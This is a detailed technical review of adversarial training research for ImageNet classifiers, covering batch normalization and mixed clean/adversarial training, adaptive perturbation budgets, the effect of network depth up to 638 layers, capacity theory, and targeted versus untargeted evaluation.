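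The winning entry was no more robust to white-box attacks than the ResNet-152 with four blocks. It scored 56.0% under PGD-10, compared with 55.7% for the ResNet-152, but only 40.4% under PGD-100, compared with 45.5%. Its training settings differed slightly, so the comparison is weak evidence about the two designs. It does show that success against other teams' attacks is a poor predictor of white-box robustness.

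The two leading teams probably finished far ahead of the rest because adversarial training on ImageNet required so much computation. Sharma and colleagues considered it the only defence that had not been completely broken, but called it "computationally impractical" on ImageNet. They therefore built their defence on the ensemble-trained and other adversarially trained networks that Google researchers had released. It reduced each colour value to four levels, added random noise, and passed the result to five of those networks. In their development tests, it kept 44.2% accuracy against the attack that had won in 2017 and 42.0% against their new attack. Against all 48 attacks together, it was among the entries that scored below 10%.

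Attackers could prepare for the released networks in advance. Sharma and colleagues' winning untargeted attack used a network trained against eight classifiers to turn a clean image into an adversarial one in a single pass. It fooled one of the eight, the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2, on 99.9% of development images. The attackers presumably had no copy of Xie and colleagues' network, and few of them could have afforded to train a similar one. The ten-point lead over second place is therefore good evidence of black-box robustness under the conditions of 2018, when most attacks came from networks without multi-step training.

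## Clean images and batch normalization in adversarial training (2019)

The feature-denoising networks were trained only on attacked images, while Kurakin and colleagues and Kannan and colleagues had mixed in clean ones. The three groups also used different networks, attacks and schedules, so their results did not show how much the clean images mattered. Xie and Yuille kept these other factors fixed, training a ResNet-152 each time with the feature-denoising recipe, which uses 30-step targeted attacks at ε = 16. Mixing in clean images lowered robust accuracy by 18.3 points, which they attributed to batch normalization. Later experiments confirmed that clean images reduced robustness but mostly did not support this explanation.

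### Removing the clean images

Xie and Yuille started with a loss that weights each clean image and its attacked version equally. They then kept all the attacked images and removed the clean ones a fifth at a time. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Clean images kept | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-100 | PGD-500 | PGD-2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 78.0 | 56.2 | 35.6 | 26.6 | 20.9 |
| 80% | 77.4 | 56.8 | 39.6 | 28.7 | 20.3 |
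| 60% | 75.5 | 54.6 | 40.3 | 23.5 | 15.3 |
| 40% | 73.9 | 54.1 | 40.2 | 33.6 | 29.1 |
| 20% | 68.0 | 54.6 | 40.6 | 34.6 | 32.1 |
| 0% | 62.3 | 52.5 | 41.7 | 39.6 | 39.2 |

Accuracy under PGD-2000 was 20.9% for the network trained with all the clean images and 39.2% for the one trained with none. The network trained with 60% of the clean images did worse than the one trained with all of them. Robustness improved only when more than half were removed.

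The ranking of the two extremes reverses in a PGD-10 test, where the mixed network scores 56.2% and the other 52.5%. The mixed network is 15.7 points more accurate on clean images, and ten attack steps are too few to erase that lead. The attack starts from a random point and moves each pixel value by one brightness level per step, so a value that starts 10 levels below the original needs 26 steps to reach 16 levels above it.

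By 100 steps, the order of the two networks has already changed. Every pixel value can reach any point in its range in that many steps, so distance cannot explain the further losses between 100 and 2,000 steps, which were 2.5 points for the network trained only on attacked images and 14.7 points for the mixed network. As with logit pairing, the attack made slow progress against the mixed network, so even 20.9% is probably an overestimate of its accuracy under attack.

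The strength of the training attack also mattered much less when training used no clean images. Five-step attacks had left the mixed network with no robustness, but a network trained only on adversarial images from these attacks still reached 35.9% accuracy under PGD-2000.

### The two-domain hypothesis

Xie and Yuille proposed that clean and adversarial images come from two different domains, meaning that their features follow different distributions. They pointed to the noisy feature maps in the feature-denoising study and to other researchers' success in training classifiers to tell the two kinds of image apart. Batch normalization would then average over both. If half the images in a minibatch are clean and half are adversarial, with means m₁ and m₂ and variances v₁ and v₂ in some channel, the layer uses

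mixed mean = (m₁ + m₂)/2

mixed variance = (v₁ + v₂)/2 + (m₁ − m₂)²/4

Suppose a channel has mean 1 and variance 1 on clean images, and mean 3 and variance 4 on adversarial ones. The mixed mean is 2 and the mixed variance is 2.5 + 1 = 3.5, so the standard deviation is 1.87. Normalizing each kind separately would give each a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Normalizing with the mixed statistics instead gives the following values.

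| Images | Mean after normalization | Standard deviation | Share of values above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −0.53 | 0.53 | 16% |
| Adversarial | 0.53 | 1.07 | 69% |

The last column assumes that the distributions are bell-shaped and that the learned scale and shift leave the values unchanged. The column matters because residual networks usually set negative values to zero after normalizing. This channel would pass on 16% of its clean values and 69% of its adversarial ones. With separate normalization, it would pass on half of each. The next layer would then have to process two quite different inputs with the same weights if normalization were shared.

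### Separate normalization and group normalization

If mixed statistics are the problem, a network that avoids them should stay robust even when its training includes clean images. Xie and Yuille tested this prediction in two ways.

*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) introduced AdvProp, a training scheme meant to raise clean accuracy. AdvProp sends clean minibatches through the usual batch normalization layers and adversarial ones through an auxiliary set, which is not needed after training. Both kinds of minibatch share all the convolutions. With attacks at ε = 4, AdvProp raised a ResNet-152's clean accuracy from 79.0% to 79.8%, while mixing clean and adversarial images without the auxiliary layers lowered it by 2.0 points.

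Xie and Yuille kept separate batch normalization statistics for clean and adversarial images, which they called mixture batch normalization, and used the adversarial statistics when measuring robustness. They also tested group normalization, which divides the channels into groups and computes a mean and variance for each group within a single image, so an image's output does not depend on the rest of the minibatch.

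| Training images | Normalization | Clean (%) | PGD-2000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | batch | 78.9 | – |
| Adversarial | batch | 62.3 | 39.2 |
| Both | batch | 78.0 | 20.9 |
| Both | separate, adversarial set in use | 64.4 | 38.3 |
| Both | separate, clean set in use | 79.3 | – |
| Both | group | 67.5 | 39.0 |

Both methods recovered nearly all the lost robustness, as the hypothesis predicts. Separate normalization has a practical drawback. It in effect makes the network two classifiers that share their filters, and someone has to choose between them before classifying an image, when they cannot know whether an attacker has altered it. Group normalization does not require this choice.

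Xie and Yuille also plotted the stored means and variances for 20 random channels of a network with separate normalization for clean and adversarial images. The values for the two kinds of image differed clearly, and the adversarial ones were larger.

They reported an exception at ε = 8, where a mixed network with ordinary batch normalization also withstood strong attacks, but they gave no figures. They suggested that smaller perturbations leave the two domains closer together, so one network can learn to handle both.

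### Later tests of the explanation

Separate normalization gives clean and adversarial images their own means and variances, and also their own learned scales and shifts. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, tested the two effects separately on ImageNet, using ResNet-50 and untargeted attacks at ε = 4. When both kinds of image shared the statistics and the scales and shifts, robust accuracy fell almost to zero by the end of training. With completely separate normalization, it stayed above 34%. A network with shared statistics but separate scales and shifts did just as well, so mixing the statistics had not caused the loss of robustness.

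Group normalization failed in these experiments unless it too had separate scales and shifts. Rebuffi and colleagues attributed the conflict with Xie and Yuille's result to their own use of untargeted attacks, which are stronger. Their standard training attack, which had only two steps, may also explain the conflict, because Xie and Yuille had found weak training attacks especially harmful when clean images were present.

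They also trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches and has no batch normalization. Mixed training gave it 82.4% clean and 0% robust accuracy. They then gave it two versions of the classification token, a small input to the network, using one for clean images and the other for adversarial images. This added 768 parameters to the network's 86 million. Robust accuracy rose to 49.9% with the adversarial token, compared with 56.2% for training on adversarial images alone. Batch normalization therefore cannot be the whole cause of the failure of mixed training, since a network without it failed in the same way.

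Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran the fuller comparison on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer residual network in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*. All four versions trained on clean and adversarial images, using the same convolutions for both. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, measured with the adversarial set of batch-normalization values where a version had two sets.

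| Shared parts of batch normalization | PGD-10, ε = 8 | AutoAttack, ε = 8 | PGD-10, ε = 16 | AutoAttack, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics, scale and shift | 49.8 | 7.0 | 29.9 | 0.5 |
| Statistics only | 51.0 | 44.6 | 30.9 | 23.4 |
| Scale and shift only | 49.4 | 43.0 | 21.9 | 10.6 |
| None | 51.3 | 46.2 | 31.7 | 23.1 |

Separate scales and shifts for clean and adversarial images were enough to recover the robustness at both perturbation budgets. Separate statistics recovered nearly all of it at ε = 8 but less than half at ε = 16, the budget Xie and Yuille had used.

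The first row also casts doubt on the exception at ε = 8. A fully shared network looked as robust as the others under PGD-10, but its accuracy fell to 7.0% under AutoAttack. Rebuffi and colleagues' shared network had failed at a smaller budget, ε = 4. The exception may hold only for targeted attacks, though neither experiment repeated Xie and Yuille's conditions.

Zhang and colleagues also found a flaw in the plot of stored statistics. The two sets of statistics came from features that had already passed through different scales and shifts. When they recomputed both sets with the same scales and shifts, the gap almost disappeared. In an ordinary network, random noise of the same size moved the statistics about as far as an attack did. They also trained a network with the statistics swapped, using the clean mean and variance for adversarial images and the adversarial ones for clean images.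 It scored 22.4% under AutoAttack at ε = 16, compared with 22.5% for the usual arrangement. The means in a real network are therefore probably much closer together than the 1 and 3 in the worked example.

Their alternative, the two-task hypothesis, is that accuracy on clean images and robustness around them are different goals that favor different weights, and that a few separate parameters let the network switch between them. In support, they gave a network with fully shared batch normalization two final layers, one for clean images and one for adversarial images, and its accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 16 rose from 0.5% to 16.5%. Penalizing differences between the clean and adversarial outputs instead raised it to 23.6% with no separate parameters. That penalty resembles logit pairing, which had added only 2.1 points in Xie and Yuille's mixed training on ImageNet, so the result may not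 carry over to larger images.

This explanation fits the later evidence better, but batch normalization could still reduce robustness. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, compared ImageNet networks with and without it. In four pairs of networks, the version with batch normalization was 2.4 to 4.2 percentage points less accurate under a weak PGD attack. None of these networks had adversarial training, so the result is only weak evidence about training on a mix of clean and adversarial images.

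In *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested mixed training on ImageNet with untargeted attacks at ε = 8. Replacing a ResNet-50 with a similar network that had no normalization layers raised clean accuracy from 59.3% to 74.1%. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 6.2% to 9.4%. The replacement also standardized its weights, so the gain does not come purely from removing batch normalization's averages.

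*DisCoPatch* (2025) still gave the original explanation, that batch normalization works poorly in adversarial settings partly because clean and adversarial images have different distributions. Ivolgina, Fletcher and Vemuri proved in *Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization* (2025) that shrinking the minibatch estimates of mean and variance makes them more accurate when attacks behave like a certain class of random noise. If Zhang and colleagues are right, inaccurate estimates were not the main problem in mixed training. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) found that removing batch normalization increased robustness but noticeably lowered test accuracy and made training harder.

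### Different statistics in training and testing

Batch normalization causes a separate problem even when every training image is adversarial, because the stored averages it uses after training may not match the minibatch statistics it uses during training. In ordinary training the two usually agree by the end. Xie and Yuille checked 20 channels of their adversarially trained ResNet-152 and found that the means agreed but some of the variances did not. If a channel's variance is typically 4 in a minibatch and the stored value is 5, its normalized values are 11% smaller in testing than in training.

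They solved this by training with the stored averages for the last ten of the 110 epochs, so that the weights could adapt to them. This needed no extra computation and raised accuracy under PGD-2000 from 39.2% to 42.2%. Clean accuracy hardly changed (62.3% before, 62.1% after). Accuracy under PGD-10 also hardly changed, so a test with only ten attack steps would have missed the improvement.

A three-point difference between one pair of networks could be partly luck, but accuracy rose in all 12 settings in which Xie and Yuille repeated the comparison, by 1.3 to 3.3 points. The settings covered different training attacks, with and without separate normalization. They also varied the minibatch size from 512 to 8,192 images with the fix in place. Accuracy stayed between 41.9% and 43.3%, and was highest at 2,048 rather than their usual 4,096.

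### The cost in clean accuracy

Training on adversarial images alone had lowered ResNet-152's clean accuracy by 16.6 points, from 78.9% to 62.3%. Group normalization with mixed training recovered 5.2 of those points and lowered accuracy under PGD-2000 by only 0.2 points. Rebuffi and colleagues' results suggest that untargeted attacks might have shown a larger drop.

Xie and Yuille took the network trained on adversarial images and retrained only its batch normalization layers on clean images for a few epochs. Clean accuracy rose to 73%, so much of the earlier loss did not come from the convolutional filters. They did not report this network's robust accuracy, and it may well have lost its robustness. In the reverse experiment, they retrained the batch normalization layers of an ordinary network on adversarial images, and it scored 0% under PGD-2000. Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022), in *On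 Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, obtained moderate robustness this way on CIFAR-10, so the failure may depend on the dataset or the budget.

Larger networks seem to lose less clean accuracy when they handle both clean and adversarial images. In Xie, Tan and colleagues' experiments at ε = 4, ordinary mixed training lowered clean accuracy by 3.2 points for ResNet-50, 2.0 for ResNet-152 and 1.4 for ResNet-200. They also compared eight AdvProp-trained EfficientNets, another family of image networks, and found that using the adversarial normalization on clean images lowered accuracy by 3.4 points in the smallest and 1.9 in the largest. EfficientNets grow in depth, width and image size together, so the trend cannot be attributed to depth alone.

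Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, blamed the fixed perturbation budget for the loss of clean accuracy. Some training images are so close to another class that a permitted change can make them look like members of that class. They show a CIFAR-10 bird that turns into something like a deer within ε = 8. Training the network to classify everything in that range as a bird will make it misclassify real deer.

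Their method gives each training image its own perturbation budget, ε. In each epoch, the program attacks the image with a slightly larger budget than before. If the network still classifies the image correctly, the program raises the budget. Otherwise, it tries the old budget and lowers it if that attack succeeds. On CIFAR-10, the program tested a budget 1.9 larger than the old one but changed the budget by only a tenth of that amount, so an image with a budget of 8 that withstood the larger attack went to 8.19. On ImageNet, every image had a budget of 16 for the first 30 epochs, and no budget could fall below 4.

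Balaji and colleagues tested ResNet-152 with targeted PGD-1000 attacks. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training budget | Clean | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 12 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 16 | 57.3 | 56.8 | 54.8 | 49.9 | 40.4 |
| Adapted to each image | 67.4 | 66.0 | 59.3 | 45.0 | 27.9 |

Adaptive budgets raised accuracy on clean images by 10.2 points and helped against small perturbations, but lowered accuracy at ε = 16 by 12.6 points. Training at a smaller fixed budget would probably also raise clean accuracy and reduce robustness at ε = 16. On CIFAR-10, Balaji and colleagues compared their method with fixed budgets from 1 to 8 and found that it gave a better trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness than any of them. On ImageNet they compared it only with a fixed budget of 16, so the gain in clean accuracy there may come partly from using smaller budgets rather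 than from adapting them.

Their fixed-budget network was also about five points less accurate on clean images than Xie and Yuille's, so it had more lost accuracy to recover. Xie and Yuille's network with group normalization had almost the same clean accuracy as the adaptive network, 67.5%, and was still 39.0% accurate at ε = 16 under an attack with twice as many steps.

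## Adversarially trained residual networks from 152 to 638 layers (2019)

Xie and Yuille then trained four deeper residual networks with the same recipe, including the stored batch-normalization averages in the last ten epochs. The largest had 638 layers, and accuracy under attack rose with each increase in depth. They concluded that networks considered deep for ordinary classification are still shallow for adversarial training.

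### Five depths with one recipe

A residual network is easy to deepen because most of its blocks have inputs and outputs of the same shape, so a designer can add more blocks without changing the layers on either side. All five networks were trained only on images altered by 30-step targeted attacks at ε = 16.

The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Network | Blocks | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-100 | PGD-2000 |
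|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 50 | 62.1 | 52.4 | 43.9 | 42.2 |
| ResNet-200 | 66 | 63.5 | 53.8 | 45.1 | 43.8 |
| ResNet-338 | 112 | 65.4 | 55.5 | 46.6 | 44.6 |
| ResNet-518 | 172 | 66.7 | 56.7 | 48.1 | 46.2 |
| ResNet-638 | 212 | 67.2 | 57.2 | 48.7 | 46.7 |

The paper's text and table give different figures for clean accuracy. The text gives 68.7% for ResNet-638, 6.1 points above ResNet-152, which implies 62.6% for ResNet-152. The table gives 67.2% and 62.1%, a difference of 5.1 points. Xie and Yuille do not explain the discrepancy. The text may describe other training runs, in which case clean accuracy could vary by a point or more between runs of the same network. The text and table agree that robust accuracy rises by 2.4 points from 152 to 338 layers.

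Xie and Yuille say only that they added more residual blocks, but the number of parameters this adds depends on where the blocks go. In the standard design, the number of filters doubles from each of the four groups of blocks to the next, so a block in the last group has 64 times as many weights as one in the first. ResNet-638 has 162 more blocks than ResNet-152, which has about 60 million weights in total. The extra blocks could add about 11 million weights if they all went into the first group, or more than 700 million if they all went into the last. The experiment therefore increased depth and parameter count together, and its results don't separate the effects of the two. All five networks had the same width, which later experiments varied.

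### The size of the gain

Accuracy under PGD-2000 rose by 4.5 points from 152 to 638 layers. Depth increased 4.2-fold, or 2.07 doublings, so each doubling added about 2.2 points. A straight line on a logarithmic depth scale fits the middle three networks to within 0.8 points. The gain per layer therefore shrank as depth increased. The first 186 added layers raised accuracy by 2.4 points and the next 300 raised it by 2.1. At this rate, each further point of robust accuracy requires a network about 38% deeper.

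Some of the differences between networks could be due to chance. For an accuracy p measured on n images, the standard error is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

For a proportion of p = 0.45 measured on n = 50,000 images, the standard error is 0.22 percentage points. Sampling error could explain part of the half-point gain from ResNet-518 to ResNet-638, but not the overall gain of 4.5 points.

Variation between training runs is harder to judge because Xie and Yuille reported one run at each depth. The minibatch experiments give some idea of how much factors other than depth can matter. Using minibatches of 2,048 images instead of 4,096 added 1.1 points for ResNet-152, a larger gain than two of the four increases in depth produced. This left ResNet-152 only half a point below ResNet-200. The deeper networks all used minibatches of 4,096, so nobody knows whether they would have gained as much from smaller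 ones.

The consistent ordering is better evidence than any single step. If depth had no effect, the five networks' accuracies would rise in exact order of depth by chance only 1 time in 120. The total gain is also four times the largest gain from minibatch size. The deeper networks therefore probably really were more accurate under this attack, although the gain per doubling could easily be off by half a point.

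Depth also did something that a weaker training attack could not. ResNet-152 became more accurate on clean images when it trained on attacks with fewer steps, but it lost robustness in exchange:

| Network | Steps in training attack | Clean (%) | PGD-2000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 30 | 62.1 | 42.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 20 | 65.4 | 40.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 10 | 65.9 | 39.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 5 | 66.9 | 37.8 |
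| ResNet-338 | 30 | 65.4 | 44.6 |
| ResNet-638 | 30 | 67.2 | 46.7 |

ResNet-338 had the same clean accuracy as the ResNet-152 trained on 20-step attacks and was 4.6 points more accurate under PGD-2000. The deeper networks improved on both measures rather than trading one for the other.

Adding layers is an inefficient way to improve robustness, since other changes to the architecture had produced similar gains with far fewer layers. Before the batch-normalization fix, four denoising blocks had raised ResNet-152's accuracy under PGD-2000 by 3.4 points. Going from 152 to 338 layers added 2.4 points, and going to 518 added 4.0.

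### Comparison with ordinary training

The claim that adversarial training needs deeper networks rests on a comparison with ordinary training. When Xie and Yuille trained the networks on clean images, going from 152 to 338 layers raised clean accuracy by only 0.5 points, and the gains levelled off after about 200 layers. With adversarial training, the same increase in depth raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points.

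The contrast is smaller when measured by the share of errors removed. After ordinary training, ResNet-152 misclassified 21.1% of images, so the 0.5-point gain from extra layers removed 2.4% of its errors. The adversarially trained version misclassified 57.8% under PGD-2000, so its 2.4-point gain removed 4.2%. By this measure, depth helped the adversarially trained network more, but less than twice as much. Neither measure is clearly better, since the last errors on a nearly solved task may be the hardest to remove.

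The comparison is also between networks that were trained differently. Clean accuracy levelled off in the networks trained on clean images, but in the adversarially trained networks it rose by 5.1 points, slightly more than robust accuracy did. The PGD-2000 attack lowered accuracy by 19.9 points in the adversarially trained ResNet-152 and by 20.5 points in the adversarially trained ResNet-638.

Kurakin and colleagues' ratio of robust to clean accuracy, which was 0.68 for ResNet-152 and 0.69 for ResNet-638, supports the same conclusion. If robust accuracy had only risen in proportion to clean accuracy, it would still have gained 3.5 of the 4.5 points. Most of the gain thus came from better classification in general, and there is little sign that the deeper networks lost a smaller share of their correct answers to the attack. The gain is still real, because a network must classify an image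 correctly without an attack for the image to count as robustly classified. But it supports only the claim that adversarially trained networks keep improving at depths where ordinary networks have stopped, which is narrower than the usual claim.

### One type of attack and one budget

Longer attacks had exposed the weakness of logit pairing, but they hardly reduced the gain from depth. Increasing the attack from 10 steps to 2,000 lowered accuracy by 10.0 to 10.9 points in all five networks, with no trend across depths. ResNet-638 led ResNet-152 by 4.8 points under PGD-10 and by 4.5 under PGD-2000. Between 500 and 2,000 steps, no network lost more than half a point. If the extra layers had worked mainly by slowing the attack down, the deeper networks should have lost more accuracy as the attack continued.

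However, every robust accuracy in the experiment was measured with PGD aimed at a randomly chosen class, and running more steps does not make up for the lack of other attacks. An untargeted attack had reduced the accuracy of an earlier ResNet-152, trained in nearly the same way, to 6.3%. At accuracies that low, the deeper networks might lead by a few points or by almost nothing.

Testing with a single attack has often overestimated robust accuracy. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, re-examined 49 models from recent papers on defences. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than reported for all but one of them, and by more than 10 points in 13 cases. The five residual networks differ by only 4.5 points, so their order could change if some had been overestimated even modestly more than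 others.

The experiment also used only one budget, ε = 16. A smaller budget makes the task easier, so the gain from depth might level off sooner, as it does in ordinary training.

No replication or re-evaluation of the 200- to 638-layer networks appears to have been published. Using a different training method, Shafahi and colleagues also found that robust accuracy rose with depth, but their deepest network had 152 layers. The amount of computation required is a likely reason for the lack of replications. Adversarial training of a plain ResNet-152 took 52 hours on 128 GPUs. If the time grows in proportion to depth, one run of ResNet-638 would take about nine days on the same machines, or more than three years on a single GPU.

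### The underfitting explanation

Xie and Yuille suggested that ResNet-152 underfits attacked images, meaning that it is too small to learn even the ones it trains on. In their view, attacked images follow a much more complex distribution than clean ones, so a network large enough to classify clean images may be too small to classify attacked ones. This fits Mądry and colleagues' finding that networks too small for PGD training could still learn to classify clean images.

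One reason they suspected underfitting was that ResNet-152 had failed to learn clean and attacked images together. Later work weakened this argument. Rebuffi and colleagues restored most of a vision transformer's robustness with only 768 extra parameters, which should be too few to fix a severe shortage of capacity.

The depth results are more direct evidence of underfitting, but they are accuracies on validation images, and underfitting means fitting the training images poorly. If ResNet-152 underfits, it should still misclassify many attacked training images at the end of training, and ResNet-638 should misclassify fewer. If both networks fit the training images about equally well, the deeper one must have done better for another reason, such as learning features that generalize better to new photographs.

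Other researchers disagreed about how well adversarially trained networks fit their training images. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, 2020) starts from the observation that adversarial training in practice reaches a low loss on attacked training images, which would leave little underfitting to explain. But that observation is about adversarial training in general, and ImageNet at ε = 16 is an unusually hard case.

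The amount of training data could also be the limit. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that in a simple model of data, learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an ordinary one, whatever the training method or type of network. They found a similar gap in experiments on standard image datasets. Results improved steadily up to 638 layers with the same 1.28 million images, which suggests that a lack of data was not the only thing limiting ResNet-152. More images might still have helped more than the added layers did.

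### What the theory of capacity proves

Xie and Yuille also cited two theoretical papers as agreeing with their results. In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed artificial tasks in which a simple classifier is accurate but only a more complex one can be robust. In the first task, each input is a list of n values, and the label is +1 or −1. Each value equals the label with probability 51% and its opposite with probability 49%.

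With 100,000 values, the sum averages 2,000 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of about 316, so a classifier that takes the sign of the sum is almost always right. But an attacker who may change each value by 0.5 can shift the sum by 50,000. Nakkiran proved that an attacker can make any linear classifier err at a substantial rate on this task. Rounding each value to the nearer of +1 and −1 before adding undoes the attack completely.

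This example shows that robustness can require a more complex classifier, though going from a linear classifier to one that rounds first is a much smaller step than going from 152 layers to 638.

Nakkiran's second example has a much larger gap. Each input contains a string of bits and one extra number that reveals the label. An ordinary classifier can read the label from that number. An attacker can erase the number, so a robust classifier has to compute the label from the bits, and Nakkiran chose a rule for which this takes exponential time. He acknowledged that such a rule is unlikely to occur in nature. The proofs show that robustness can require more capacity, but they don't establish whether it does for photographs.

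On his account, current classifiers have to trade clean accuracy for robustness because they are too simple, so larger ones should lose less. The residual networks fit this prediction, as adversarial training lowered ResNet-152's clean accuracy by 16.8 points and ResNet-338's by about 14.0.

The other paper, *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019), measures capacity by VC dimension, the largest number of points for which a class of classifiers can produce every possible combination of labels. A class with a VC dimension of about n·log n is enough to fit any labels on n points. Gao and colleagues proved that if the classifier must also give the right label throughout a ball around each point, the VC dimension must be at least of order n·d, where d is the number of input values.

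For networks with H layers and W weights, the VC dimension is roughly H·W·log W. Doubling the depth with similar layers doubles both H and W, while doubling the width quadruples W and leaves H unchanged, so either change increases the VC dimension about fourfold. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer depth to width, though Gao and colleagues took it as support for wider networks.

Another of their theorems, even less favourable to depth, guarantees that adversarial training reaches a low loss on the training attack if the network is wide enough, but the required width grows with the sixteenth power of the number of layers. Going from 152 to 638 layers would multiply that term by about nine billion. This reflects a loose method of proof more than the behaviour of real networks, and they noted that their analysis ignores every useful feature of a network's structure except its width.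 They cited Xie and Yuille as evidence that depth matters, but Xie and Yuille also cited them, so the agreement between the two papers adds no independent support for depth.

The bounds also do not explain why ResNet-152 in particular would be too small. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, note that a VC dimension of order n·d requires at least order √(n·d) parameters. For ImageNet, with 1.28 million images of 150,528 values each, that is about 440,000 parameters, ignoring constant factors. Inception v3 already has more than 50 times as many.

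Kim and colleagues also showed that the number of parameters needed for robustness depends on the size of the attack relative to the distance between differently labelled points. For very small attacks, robustness needs no more parameters than ordinary fitting, up to logarithmic factors. For larger attacks, they constructed datasets that require a wide first hidden layer, however many layers follow it. Inserting residual blocks doesn't change the first layer, so this requirement applies equally to ResNet-152 and ResNet-638.

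A later theorem sets a much higher requirement. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. They proved that a function which fits n noisy examples more closely than the noise allows must have

L ≥ about √( n·d / p )

where p is the number of parameters. To keep L at a constant size, p must therefore be of order n·d.

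The proof starts with a single fixed function. In many high-dimensional distributions, a function with a small L is nearly constant across most inputs, so its chance of matching n random labels is at most about exp(−n·d/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, so p must be at least about n·d/L² for any of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the labels. The argument assumes that the weights are not enormous, which is one reason it can require far more parameters than the VC bound does.

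Bubeck and Sellke applied this to ImageNet in what they called a highly speculative calculation. They counted 14 million images and assumed that the effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude below the number of pixel values. This gave an estimate of 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robustly trained networks of the time. The adversarial training experiments used less than a tenth as many images, which would lower the estimate to about 1 to 10 billion. The theorem also measures changes by Euclidean distance instead of a limit on each pixel, and it concerns the fit to training data, not accuracy on new images.

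Bubeck and Sellke cited Xie and Yuille's work among the evidence that larger networks improve robustness more than they improve ordinary accuracy. Their law fits that general finding better than it fits the claim about depth, because it counts parameters wherever they are in the network. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to functions with several outputs, such as classifiers, and to data that are not independent, but the requirement is still a number of parameters.

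Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) analysed the effect of depth separately in *Robustness in deep learning*. In "lazy" training, where the weights stay close to their initial values, depth improved robustness under one common way of choosing those values and reduced it under two others. They studied average robustness rather than robustness to the worst permitted change, so their results don't predict how a 638-layer network will perform under PGD.

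## Untargeted attacks and low-cost training at smaller perturbations (2019 and 2020)

Xie and Yuille tested their networks of up to 638 layers only with attacks aimed at a random wrong class, all at ε = 16. When researchers at DeepMind used untargeted attacks, which succeed if the network predicts any wrong class, the published 152-layer networks lost most of their remaining accuracy. Around the same time, two other groups used untargeted attacks with smaller perturbations (ε = 2 and 4) and trained robust ImageNet networks on a single machine with four GPUs.

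### Random targets and untargeted attacks

How hard an attack is depends on the wrong class it has to produce. A small change to a photograph of a malamute may be enough to get it classified as "husky" but not as "teapot". An untargeted attacker can always choose the easiest class, while an attacker who draws a target at random from the 999 wrong classes seldom gets one similar to the true class. Even for a photograph of a dog, only 119 of the 999 are other breeds, so 88% of the time the target is not a dog.

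Athalye and colleagues argued for random targets because confusing two breeds of dog may matter little. An untargeted score on ImageNet partly measures how well a network separates classes that many people would also confuse. But a defender cannot choose the attacker's aim, and nearly any wrong label will do for someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter. A random target is also an odd model of an attacker, who would either have a reason for wanting a particular mistake or take the easiest one.

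### Results at ε = 16 and ε = 4

In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues ran targeted and untargeted attacks on ResNet-152 networks. Their untargeted attack raised the highest wrong logit relative to the true class's logit, which they had found more damaging than raising the usual loss. It took 200 steps from each of 20 random starting points and counted as successful if any attempt succeeded. To save computation, they used only the first 1,000 images.

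The feature-denoising project published the networks with plain PGD training and with denoising blocks at ε = 16. Qin and colleagues trained the others. The last column gives the share of images for which a random-target attack made the network predict the target class. All figures are percentages.

| Training | ε | Clean accuracy | Untargeted accuracy | Random target reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
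| Plain PGD | 16 | 64.1 | 6.3 | 40.0 |
| PGD with denoising blocks | 16 | 66.8 | 7.5 | 38.0 |
| Local linearity | 16 | 51.2 | 6.1 | 43.8 |
| Plain PGD | 4 | 69.2 | 39.7 | 0.5 |
| PGD with denoising blocks | 4 | 69.7 | 38.9 | 0.4 |
| Local linearity | 4 | 72.7 | 47.0 | 0.4 |

At ε = 16, every network's accuracy was below 8% under the untargeted attack. At ε = 4, the random-target attack almost never succeeded, so its results did not distinguish the three networks, although their accuracies under the untargeted attack differed by up to eight percentage points.

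An accuracy near 40% measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the difference between two such accuracies has a standard error of about 2.2 points if the errors are independent. The result for the denoising blocks at ε = 4 is therefore compatible with anything from a loss of five points to a gain of 3.5. The white-box evidence that the blocks help is still limited to random targets at ε = 16.

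The local linearity network's 7.3-point lead is more than three standard errors, so sampling error is unlikely to explain it. Variation between training runs still could, because there is only one network for each method.

Qin and colleagues suspected that ε = 16 is too large. In one photograph of a bobsled, an attack at this budget erased the curb beside the sled and drew faint objects on the white background, changes a person can see. If they are right, the scores below 8% are low partly because the test was unreasonable. The depth results from 152 to 638 layers used the same budget, so the same doubt applies to them.

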